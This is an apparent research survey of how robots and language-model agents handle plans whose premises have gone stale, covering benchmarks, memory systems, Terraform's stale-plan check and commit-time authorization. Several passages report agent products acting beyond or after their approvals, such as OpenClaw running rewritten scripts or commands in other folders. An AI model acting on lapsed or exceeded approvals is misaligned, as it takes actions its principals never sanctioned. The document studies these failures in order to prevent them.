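Many robots now have to choose several times a second whether to keep following a plan or recheck it. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into movements for a robot. The larger models are too slow to produce each movement separately, so they predict a sequence of movements, called an *action chunk*. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before it uses a new prediction. Each chunk is a very short plan that depends mainly on the scene developing as the model expected.

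In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) tested robots that needed a new movement every 20 milliseconds. Their model predicted movements in chunks of 50. With the usual method, the robot made 25 of them, which took half a second, then paused while the model computed the next chunk.

Computation adds further delay. Their model took 76 milliseconds, and the network connection added 10 to 20. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) reports about 170 milliseconds for a single pass of its model. The problem is likely to grow. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that delay matters more as models get larger and robots need faster control.

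If the robot keeps moving during the computation, its movements are always somewhat out of date. *Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a movement may rest on an observation as old as the delay plus the time between chunks. With a delay of six control steps and a new chunk every 25, that is up to 31 steps, or about 0.6 seconds on a robot like the one above, which is long enough for a cup to slip out of a gripper.

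Success falls as robots go longer without looking. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, ran one widely used model, π0.5, with chunks of different lengths. Longer chunks cut the number of calls to the model to about a quarter, but success fell from about 64 per cent to below 49 per cent. Sendai and colleagues found a similar decline with a smaller model on ten simulated tasks, each attempted 50 times:

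| Movements per chunk | Delay in control steps | Success | Success with a correction at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 0 | 72.2% | 81.6% |
| 40 | 10 | 64.4% | 84.2% |

The last column comes from a second, much smaller network that runs at every control step and adjusts only the next movement in the chunk to suit the latest camera image. The researchers made *c* in the interval formula very small, so the robot could check constantly.

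Calling the full model more often can make things worse. Suppose a robot arm is approaching an obstacle and its current chunk takes it over the top. A new chunk, computed from a slightly later image, goes underneath. Either route would work, but switching suddenly between them jerks the arm, and averaging them may send it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues' method, *real-time chunking*, makes each new chunk continue from the old one:

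1. The model starts computing the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one.
2. It treats the movements that the robot will make during the computation as fixed.
3. It fills in the rest using the latest image. It stays close to the old chunk at first and departs from it more freely later on.
4. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready.

In simulated tasks of throwing, catching and balancing, real-time chunking coped with delay better than the alternatives. It also did better the more often it replanned, which was not true of simply switching chunks. Black and colleagues then ran 480 trials with real robots on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, and added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay in some trials. Robots using real-time chunking got as much done in a given time despite the added delay. Robots that paused between chunks got less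 done as the delay grew, and those that averaged overlapping chunks shook so badly that they triggered their protective stop.

A later version trains the model to expect the delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version beat the original in simulation at delays of two control steps or more. On real robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the two versions performed about equally, and the new one cut the delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds.

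These methods make delay less harmful but don't remove it. A small check-to-use gap remains while the robot makes the movements that the model treats as fixed. If the cup slips during those movements, the new chunk arrives too late to change them.

### Looking again only when something is wrong

The methods so far call the model on a schedule. Pan and colleagues instead let the robot follow a long chunk and interrupt it only when the scene stops matching expectations. A small network predicts how the camera image should change after each movement, and a monitor compares this with the actual change. If the mismatch stays unusually high for several steps in a row, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and calls the model again. The monitor ignores single spikes because they might be glitches in the image.

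Pan and colleagues tested this on 50 simulated tasks, with 5,000 attempts for each method:

| Method | Success | Calls to the model per attempt | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chunks of 50 | 65.4% | 5.74 | 8.10 ms |
| Fixed chunks of 30 | 69.4% | 9.41 | 9.98 ms |
| Chunks of 50 with the monitor | 73.1% | 6.88 | 10.02 ms |

The important comparison is with the shorter fixed interval in the second row, which used almost the same computing time as the monitor but achieved less. Some of the monitor's advantage may have come from another part of the system, which steers the first new chunk after an interruption back towards the intended path.

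The monitor measures how unusual each mismatch is by comparing it with recent ones. This is suitable when some scenes are harder to predict than others, but the monitor could miss a slow drift because the recent mismatches would drift too.

### SyncPlan's learned detector

A mismatch between expected and actual images may have nothing to do with the plan. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector trained to respond only to changes that affect the remaining steps. A language model coordinates several characters in a video game by writing all their action lists in a single call, including instructions to wait for a teammate or for some condition in the game. The characters follow their lists and consult the model again only if the detector fires or they end up waiting for one another in a circle.

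The detector is a small neural network that runs on every frame of the game. It receives three kinds of information:

- which characters and objects the remaining steps involve
- the current state of every character and object it tracks, such as a character's health
- how those states have changed over the last three frames

The detector uses these to estimate the probability that the plan needs correcting, and calls the language model if the estimate exceeds 0.7. In one match, an enemy arrived unexpectedly and a supporting character's health dropped. The remaining plan relied on that character, so the detector called the language model, and the new plan pulled the character back to heal the others.

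You et al. compared the detector with two fixed replanning schedules and with no detector. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, and Honor of Kings, a battle game between teams of five. In some Overcooked games, they disrupted the plan by making a cook drop an item, scattering the contents of a pot or moving a cook across the kitchen.

| When the system replanned | Overcooked, undisturbed | Overcooked, disrupted | Honor of Kings |
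|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 96.0% | 82.3% | 71.4% |
| Two fixed schedules | 17.6% and 29.4% | 23.5% and 23.5% | 73.0% and 77.1% |
| Learned detector | 96.0% | 94.1% | 86.3% |

The fixed schedules did very badly in Overcooked even when nothing disturbed the plan, so staleness can't be the reason. You et al. explain that needless replanning disrupts lists of actions that the characters have partly completed. This overadaptation can do far more harm than the time spent on the check. Anyone using the interval formula for such a system would have to include that harm in *c*.

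It also makes the fixed schedules a weak baseline. Real-time chunking did better the more often it replanned, because each new chunk had to continue the old one. A schedule that protected half-finished actions in the same way might do much better in Overcooked than these two did.

Comparing the detector with no detector is fairer, but the evidence is weaker. The percentages for disrupted Overcooked match 16, 14 and 4 successes in 17 games, so the detector's advantage over having none may be two games. Before reinforcement learning, the coordinator succeeded in 88.7 per cent of disrupted games with the detector and 81.4 per cent without it. Those figures have smaller margins of error and also favour the detector, as do the Honor of Kings results. The detector probably helps, but its benefit is much less certain than the harm from those fixed schedules.

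In separate tests, the detector caught 99 per cent of the frames in which the plan had gone stale, and about 73 per cent of its alarms were correct. If plans went stale less often in practice than in the test data, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The detector also had an advantage in Overcooked that an agent in a company would seldom have. Its designers trained it on the same three kinds of disruption that they later used to test it, so the results don't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. They also chose in advance which characters and objects it would track, and wrote a rule for each game to decide which of these mattered to a given step. Like a monitor built by goal regression, the detector therefore can't detect changes to anything its designers left out.

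## Do language-model agents notice when a premise has failed?

Unlike SyncPlan's detector, a language model doesn't need a list of things to track. It has learned a great deal about how computers, offices and people usually work, so it might recognise a failed premise that nobody thought to write down. Researchers have recently begun to test whether it does, and they find that agents often come across evidence that a premise has failed, but many misread it or carry on as though they had never seen it.

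### Breaking an assumption on purpose

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Such an agent might save its results in a folder without considering whether it has permission to, because it nearly always has. The researchers wanted to break assumptions of this kind and see how agents coped. They couldn't list the assumptions in advance, since agents solve the same task in many different ways. So they built a program called AGNI, which extracts assumptions from runs that have already succeeded. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 at every stage:

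1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task several times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 examines the attempts and lists what they relied on, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a program.
3. It proposes a change that would break one of these assumptions and alters the task's environment to match. The instruction and the test for success stay the same.
4. It writes a solution for the altered task. AGNI keeps the change only if this solution works and the task's original solution now fails.
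5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task without any warning. AGNI requires at least one success, and checks that the successful attempts met the change and dealt with it rather than cheating the test.

This produced 345 pairs of usual and altered tasks from three collections: Endless Terminals, TB-Lite and Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. The first two columns of figures give success rates on Endless Terminals, and the rest show how many percentage points each model lost when the task was altered.

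| Model | Usual tasks | Altered tasks | Fall, Endless Terminals | Fall, TB-Lite | Fall, Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 21.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 25.5 | 29.3 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 25.3 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 20.8 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 35.1 | 14.7 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 31.7 | 23.4 |
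| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Average scores fell less on Terminal-Bench 2 partly because they were lower to begin with. As a share of successes on the usual tasks, the average losses were 37, 41 and 29 per cent.

How well a model did on the usual tasks was a poor guide to how well it coped with altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini did better than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the usual Endless Terminals tasks but scored 12 points lower on the altered ones. A company that chose an agent by its score in a stable test could easily pick the one that copes worse with unexpected changes.

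AGNI discards every change that leaves the original solution working, so the drops in performance show how much damage a relevant change does, but not how often changes are relevant.

### From noticing to acting

Singh and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 read the altered Endless Terminals runs turn by turn and label how far each agent got in dealing with the change. Comparing GPT-5.5 with Grok-4.20 is the most informative part of the study.

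| Stage the agent reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% of runs | 80.0% of runs |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often. But once they had recognised it, GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in about 96 per cent of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 59 per cent. The models that adapted poorly retried failed approaches more often and stopped sooner. The three best adapters took between 1.4 and 2.2 more turns on altered tasks than on the usual ones, while the three worst took less than one more.

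GPT-5.5 had some advantages in this comparison. It had already solved every task that was altered at least once, which was not true of any other model. It also labelled the runs, and it may follow its own reasoning more easily than another model's. These advantages might account for some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, but they don't explain why Grok-4.20 so often recognised a change and then didn't respond to it.

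In another test, the researchers added a description of the change to the instruction, but no advice on how to deal with it. This recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the success that the models had lost, with a range of 59.2 to 82.1 per cent across individual models. Even if agents usually recognise the change unaided, the description also gave them the diagnosis. For example, a "permission denied" error shows that something is wrong, but not that the folder is read-only, which is what the agent needs to fix.

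This suggests that the monitors described earlier could help. A monitor that tracks who uses the old database could tell the agent on Friday that billing connected on Wednesday, leaving it only the last part of the problem to solve. The agent might still fail at that part, since more than a quarter of the lost success was not recovered.

### More reasoning and more training

Some models solved more tasks when they could reason for longer before each command. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 per cent of the altered Endless Terminals tasks at its low reasoning setting and 61.9 per cent at its high one. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 22.2 to 35.3 per cent. Kimi-2.6 did best at its medium setting, with 74.7 per cent, and dropped to 70.8 per cent at high.

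Training had a larger effect, although the researchers had the resources to test it on only two small models. They first used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it completes a task, with only unaltered tasks. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on unaltered tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on altered ones. When altered tasks made up half of the training set, it reached between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent on altered tasks it had not seen, and did about as well as before on unaltered ones.

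The researchers then had the model label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on altered tasks to 37.9 per cent. Extra rewards for particular patterns of labels added at most one percentage point, and one of them lowered success to 25.1 per cent.

Other results make the case for training on altered tasks less clear. A model trained with a different method, ECHO, succeeded on 26.3 per cent of the altered tasks without having trained on any, so better general training may achieve nearly as much. The benefit of training on altered tasks carried over only weakly to TB-Lite, where success on altered tasks rose from 2.7 per cent to at most 5.0 per cent. AGNI produced both the training tasks and the test tasks, so the results don't show how the model would handle very different kinds of change.

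All of these environments were altered before the agent started work, and none changed while it was working. AGNI therefore tests how agents respond to premises that were false from the start, not to changes after approval, which may be harder to handle. In the database move, the agent might have its own note from Monday, correct when written, that only one application uses the old database. An agent in AGNI has only a general expectation to overcome. A read-only folder also produces an error as soon as the agent tries to write to it, while the billing connection produces none.

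### Facts that expire without anyone saying so

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation by testing what assistants do with old conversations. A user says that they enjoy riding a bike to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday", and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should no longer suggest the bike. The researchers call this an *implicit conflict*, in which a new fact invalidates an old one without anyone saying so.

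Some of the conflicts concern a single fact, as when a user who once lived in Seattle sets up utilities at a new flat in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one fact affects a different one. The billing case is of this second kind, because the agent would learn a fact about billing and have to work out what it meant for the deletion.

STALE has 400 of these conflicts, buried in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). For each conflict, the researchers ask three kinds of question:

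- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A leading question takes the old fact for granted. One asks for a bike maintenance plan, since the user rides every day.
- A practical question mentions neither fact but depends on the new one, such as a request for a commuting plan for this week.

The table averages each model's results over the two kinds of conflict.

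| System | Direct | Leading | Practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 33.0% | 1.5% | 32.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini-3.1-pro, from Google, had the best score of any model working alone. It usually identified an expired fact when the question asked about it directly, but it answered most of the questions that presupposed the old fact as if it were still true. This matters for approved plans because an approval presupposes every premise of the plan. If the client wrote on Friday, "Please go ahead and delete the old database now that nothing uses it", that would be a leading question in STALE's sense.

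The scoring of the leading questions is strict. An assistant does no harm by writing a maintenance plan for a bike its owner can't ride this month, because the bike needs maintenance anyway. Some of the conflicts are also only probable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a desert scorpion in their boot. The assistant is expected to conclude that the user has moved, but they might be on holiday. Human experts reviewed every conflict, and the language model that marked the answers agreed with human markers 95.8 per cent of the time. A few debatable items can't explain scores as low as 2 or 4 per cent.

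Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in LightMem, the best of five existing memory systems they tested. These systems store extracts from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones when the user asks a question. For the leading questions, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5 per cent of the time, but the answer was still wrong in 99 per cent of those cases. The problem began when LightMem stored the new fact and looked up three existing entries to compare with it. These included the old fact in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 per cent of those old facts for updating, so both versions usually stayed in memory with equal status.

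When new information arrives, CUPMEM, a system the researchers built, checks which stored facts it might affect, including facts on other subjects. It marks each as current, outdated or uncertain before anyone asks a question. With CUPMEM, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.0 per cent overall but only 37.5 per cent on the practical questions, well below Gemini-3.1-pro without any memory system. Marking a fact as outdated evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use the replacement.

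The 55.2 per cent appears to have remained the best result from a model alone for some months. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), a later paper, still cited it.

### Old evidence beside new

An agent that looks before it acts will often have the old fact and the new one in front of it at the same time. Hu and Ramachandran examined how small versions of the Qwen3 model, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, choose between them. (The parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest models have far more.)

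One finding was that when a task depended on an outdated stored fact, the models acted on it between 92 and 100 per cent of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because the models had no other information in those tests and so had no way to detect that anything was wrong.

The more useful tests gave the models an old note that listed Room A and also a current entry from an authoritative source, such as a calendar that listed Room B. The researchers then made the old note gradually more convincing, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry.

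| Model size | Followed a plain old note | Followed the most misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models resisted an ordinary old note but were the most easily misled by one with a false date, because they read dates more accurately. Even a one-day difference was enough to mislead them. The models were following a sensible rule, to prefer the newest record, but the researchers had designed these records to defeat it.

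The same thing could happen by accident. If an agent rewrites its Monday notes as a summary on Friday morning, the summary is dated Friday although everything in it dates from Monday. It would then look like more recent evidence than a connection record from Wednesday.

Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect. Attaching the source and time to each item raised the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model from 41 to 95 per cent, and removing the outdated item raised it to 100 per cent. The two smallest models reached 95 per cent only when the researchers removed the outdated item.

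In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the presence of an outdated fact reduces a model's accuracy. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When one statement gave the current answer and the others were irrelevant, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one irrelevant statement with one that gave the outdated answer. Accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B, and in every new error the model gave the outdated answer.

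The updates in this test were invented, and the facts they replaced often matched what the models had learned in training. For example, one statement credits *The Marriage of Figaro* to Beaumarchais, who wrote it, and a later one credits it to Thomas Kyd. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on its general knowledge, so the experiment probably overstates the influence of an outdated fact about, say, a company's servers.

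These results suggest that it is better to settle which facts are current before the agent has to act on them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, extend this approach to memories that depend on an outdated one, although they supplied the dependencies in advance in their small test.

### How often missed changes cause failures

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied failures of every kind in more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40.

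One category covers disturbances in the environment and failures to detect a change. In one database example, someone renames a table's columns while an agent is working. The agent doesn't check the table again and keeps writing queries for the old columns. Some queries fail, and others return wrong results without an error.

Wang and colleagues attribute 72.5 per cent of failures to problems that arise while the agent works through its task, and the rest to limits in its design, such as its memory. Missed changes are only part of the first group, which also includes misread instructions, bad planning and early mistakes that spread to later steps. In the longest tasks, the main causes were bad planning and forgetting constraints the user had stated earlier.

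The study varied the length of the tasks but not how often the environment changed, so it can't show how many failures would come from missed changes in a company where other teams alter the systems every day.

### Agents also drift from sound plans

The evidence so far suggests that agents hold on to old assumptions too long. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that agents also often fail to follow their own plans. The researchers tested a common arrangement in which a model writes a plan and then chooses one action at a time with the plan in view, but nothing forces it to follow the plan.

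Three models worked on household tasks in a text-based simulation, two sets of web tasks, and software repairs. They carried out every step of their plan in order in 42 to 68 per cent of runs on WebArena, one of the web sets, but in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs on the other tasks. They followed longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven.

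These percentages are rough, because even people agree only weakly on whether an agent followed its plan. The researchers used a program to match each planned step to the agent's actions, and compared its results with the judgments of two people on 100 household runs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the program's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.35.

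Some of the departures may also have been sensible. The program would count an agent as failing to follow its plan even if, like PLANEX, it skipped a step that was no longer needed.

Still, Oota and colleagues made no changes to the world during these tasks, so a failed premise is unlikely to explain most of the departures. An agent can abandon sound plans and carry out stale ones if its reasons for departing have little to do with whether the premises still hold. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 plans, 50 of them stale, an agent that departed from 60 per cent of its plans at random would carry out 20 stale plans and depart from 570 sound ones.

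DeepSeek-V4-Flash was tested in both this study and AGNI. It followed its plans in 25 to 45 per cent of runs on the three less orderly sets of tasks, yet it was among the best of the seven models at coping with broken assumptions. The tasks were different, so this is weak evidence that a model can follow its plans loosely and still adapt well.

Oota and colleagues also ran the models under programs that control how they use a plan. One made the model finish its original plan unrevised, and another let it revise the rest of the plan after every step. Revising gave the better average in seven of the 12 combinations of model and task set, and the fixed plan did in the other five. As in Schut and Wooldridge's simulations, frequent reconsideration had no reliable advantage when little was changing.

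### Tests in which the world changes during the task

A direct test of staleness has to change something after the agent has started. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a cab-booking service. The simulated clock keeps running while the model computes its next action, so messages can arrive and facts can change before it acts. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the test, contrasts this with VendingBench, an earlier test in which time advances only when the agent acts and new events arrive in a batch each simulated morning.

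The best model, GPT-5 at its high setting, completed 42 per cent of Gaia2's scenarios but failed on those with tight time limits. Kimi-K2 scored highest among the models that anyone can download, at 21 per cent. These totals combine seven abilities, including search and working with other agents, so they are a poor measure of adaptation alone.

One group of scenarios focuses on adapting to events. In Froger and colleagues' example, a user who is meeting a friend to view a property asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another property or time. The user thus tells the agent what event to watch for and how to respond. The agent also receives alerts about important events. A model could do well at this and still miss the billing connection, which nobody had asked it to look for. Another group adds spam and random tool failures. It is a useful test of overadaptation because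 the right response to spam is to carry on.

*DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how to generate such tests automatically from tasks in which nothing originally changed. Its program adds three kinds of events: the user changes the request, something in the environment changes, or outside news affects the task, such as a typhoon warning at a flight's destination. Events also differ in how the agent can learn of them. A *loud* event comes with a notification, a *silent* one, like the change to the billing connection, comes without one, and a *partial* one reveals only some of what has happened.

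The program can time an event to happen just after the agent checks something. For example, an agent might confirm that a hotel room is free, only for another guest to take it before the agent books. This creates a gap between check and use, much like the one in the AWS outage.

DynaWeave also adjusts the test for success. If the user moves a meeting from 15:30 to 16:00, the agent must book the new time. If the room becomes unavailable, the agent must find another way to hold the meeting at the original time, because nobody has agreed to move it. Under the strictest checks, the program accepts an event only if a solution to the original task now fails and an adapted one passes.

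Yang and colleagues used the program to collect 2,095 examples of a stronger model dealing with such events, and trained three small Qwen3.5 models on them. All three improved on Gaia2 and on two other tests in which conditions change during the task. CostBench alters the prices and availability of the agent's tools, and ToolMaze makes tools fail, sometimes without reporting an error. The smallest model's completion rate on CostBench rose from 3.0 to 70.3 per cent. A model that starts at 3 per cent can hardly use the tools, so much of that gain probably came from learning basic tool use. On ToolMaze, the largest model scored 32.28, slightly more than Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, which scored 32.19 and is far more capable in general.

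### Do agents persist because of what they have invested?

People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because they have already put a lot into it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. This is one possible reason for the plan continuation errors described earlier, and language models might have learned the tendency from human writing.

The closest evidence of escalation in these studies is that weaker models in AGNI tended to repeat commands that had failed. Wang and colleagues give a similar example of a web agent that repeatedly clicks the same unresponsive element. But repetition alone doesn't show escalation, since an agent that can't work out why a command failed may repeat it for lack of a better idea. The weaker models also tended to stop early, whereas escalation would lead them to spend more effort on the failing approach.

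An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving the same agent the same bad news after 5 steps of work and after 50, with the same amount of work left. If the agent were less willing to change course after 50 steps, its past effort would be affecting its decision. Singh and colleagues similarly suggest extending AGNI to test whether agents give up an unpromising strategy as evidence against it builds up.

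### Newer models

Most of these scores come from models that their developers have since replaced. Singh and colleagues tested no Claude or Gemini models and nothing newer than GPT-5.5. Chao and colleagues included Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4 but no Claude model. Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Hu and Ramachandran's largest model is a small fraction of the size of a leading one.

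Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.5 lost 9 points on Terminal-Bench 2, where GPT-5.4-mini lost 29, and Gemini-3.1-pro scored more than twice as high on STALE as the lightweight version of Gemini. But GPT-5.4 scored below that lightweight model on STALE, and in AGNI, models that were better at ordinary tasks did not reliably adapt better. An organisation that wants to know whether a new model would stop before deleting the billing records will have to test it on similar changes in circumstances, including unannounced ones.

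## When does an approval stop covering the action?

Language-model agents often carry on with a plan even when they have evidence against it, so leaving the last check to the agent is risky. Engineers can instead put the check in the system that carries out the action. A database server, for example, could refuse to delete a database if the client's approval no longer applied. To program such a refusal, somebody has to define when an approval lapses.

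The difficulty comes from the check-to-use gap, which in the AWS outage let an old plan overwrite a newer one. An approval may also rest on evidence that is already old. If the client approves the database move on Monday using a list of connected systems from the previous Friday, and the agent deletes the database on the Friday after the approval, the list is a week old by then. Attackers can exploit such gaps, but the changes considered here are ordinary, such as a colleague connecting a billing system.

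### Terraform's stale-plan check

Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates and changes servers, storage and networks to match a written description. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends that Terraform produce a plan, a person review it, and Terraform then apply exactly that plan. The review may take days, and the infrastructure can change in the meantime.

Terraform keeps a record, called the *state*, of the resources it manages. In kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a contributor explains how Terraform uses the state to detect stale plans. Each new version of the state gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan includes the number of the version it was based on. When someone applies the plan, Terraform compares that number with the latest one. If the plan was based on version 41 and the state has reached version 42, Terraform stops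 and reports that the saved plan is stale.

This check catches changes that other Terraform runs have made. If two engineers save plans on Monday and one applies hers on Tuesday, the other has to make a new plan. A run that changes nothing creates no new version, so other plans stay valid. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* adds that Terraform locks the record while it applies a plan, so no other run can change the record halfway through.

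Terraform's check can miss changes made outside Terraform, because they don't alter its record. HashiCorp demonstrates this with a plan to add a file to a storage bucket. The user saves the plan, deletes the bucket directly through AWS and then applies the plan. Terraform starts applying it and fails only when AWS reports that the bucket does not exist. Terraform's record still lists the bucket after the failure.

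In that case a step had become impossible, so the user at least saw an error, but the billing connection would produce none. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* warns that Terraform can't detect changes to things it does not manage, such as an application installed by hand on a virtual machine. If Terraform managed the old database but not the connections to it, the record would not change between Monday and Friday, so the plan would pass.

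HashiCorp addresses part of this problem by advising organisations to prevent changes outside the approved process, approve plans promptly and let only one plan wait for approval at a time. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, the company's hosted service discards a saved plan when the record changes, and may discard one that nobody has confirmed within a few weeks.

Terraform can also make a new plan and apply it immediately, without review. This leaves almost no time for the plan to go stale, but HashiCorp recommends it only for infrastructure that isn't critical. Approval of an earlier plan doesn't cover the new one.

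### Commit-time authorization

Terraform's check compares a plan with one record. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a broader test called *commit-time authorization*. Whatever component makes a change permanent must find one complete justification for that exact change, and the justification must hold at the moment the change takes effect. It has five parts:

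| Part | What must hold | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody with authority has given permission and not withdrawn it | The client still permits the deletion |
| Premises | The facts behind the permission are still true | Nothing uses the old database |
| Dependencies | The steps that had to come first are finished | The copy and the redirection are complete |
| Binding | The request is for exactly what the permission covers | The command names this database and no other |
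| Path | The run making the request may still proceed | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run |

Completing a step is not enough to justify the next one if something has since undone its result. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that opens a cabinet and confirms that it is open. If the cabinet then closes, the robot can't put anything inside until it opens it again. The justification for the next action therefore has to include the premise that the cabinet is still open, as well as a check that the robot completed the opening step.

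Commit-time authorization would stop the deletion on Friday if somebody had listed "nothing uses the old database" as a premise. Santos-Grueiro proves with a computer-checked model that the method never allows a change without a complete justification. But the proof assumes that the policy names every relevant fact, so it doesn't cover premises that nobody wrote down.

The sale of the application is a different problem because the grant lapses only when the client withdraws it. A client who agrees to a sale on Thursday may not remember approving the database move on Monday. To handle this case, the policy would also need a premise about the client's later decisions, or an expiry date after which the agent must ask again.

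Some agent products have acted on approvals after the facts behind them changed. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published faults, since corrected, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, something changed after the approval. OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten since the user approved it, or carry out a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy. In the other 12, the approval never covered what the product did, as when OpenClaw ran an approved command in a different folder. Thirteen of the 17 faults were in one product, so the collection doesn't show how common such faults are.

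### How two invalid approvals can look like a valid one

A system might check the five parts separately, asking whether there is a live grant, then whether there is a current premise, and so on. Santos-Grueiro shows why this is unsafe with an example about changing a support ticket:

1. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which moves to version 8.
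3. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8, then withdraws it.
4. Nobody withdraws approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the permission still live? | Yes | No |
| Does it describe the current ticket? | No, it was for version 7 | Yes |

Neither approval permits the change now. But a program that runs two separate checks will find a live permission in approval 3 and a statement that matches the current ticket in approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so the program allows the change even though nobody has a live approval for it at version 8.

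The remedy is to label each piece of evidence with the approval it belongs to and require all the labels to match. The same rule keeps a valid approval in force when another lapses. If the manager restored approval 4, the change could go ahead on that approval alone, even though approval 3 is outdated.

Santos-Grueiro found this kind of mixing only in constructed cases, not in the published faults. It could plausibly arise wherever one service tracks permissions and another tracks the things they apply to, because each can return a correct result without any information about the request the other received.

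### Making the check and the action one operation

Even a check made just before the action leaves a short gap in which the justification can lapse. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the action in a single, indivisible operation that makes the change only if the check passes. If the delayed AWS program had compared plan versions in the same transaction that overwrote the directory entry, the overwrite would have failed.

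Making sure an approval is still valid when the change happens is simple if one service holds both the approval and the thing to be changed. If two services hold them, neither can freeze the other's records while it works. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*. The approval service checks the justification and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for that exact action. The other service then makes the change and uses up the permit in a single operation.

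Santos-Grueiro compared this with simpler checks in 300 runs of a workflow that changed a ticket, in which the approval and the ticket belonged to separate services. In the cases where the manager withdrew the approval, the results were:

| Check | Approval withdrawn before the last check | Approval withdrawn after it |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket version only | Change goes through | Change goes through |
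| Both services, then act | Refused | Change goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

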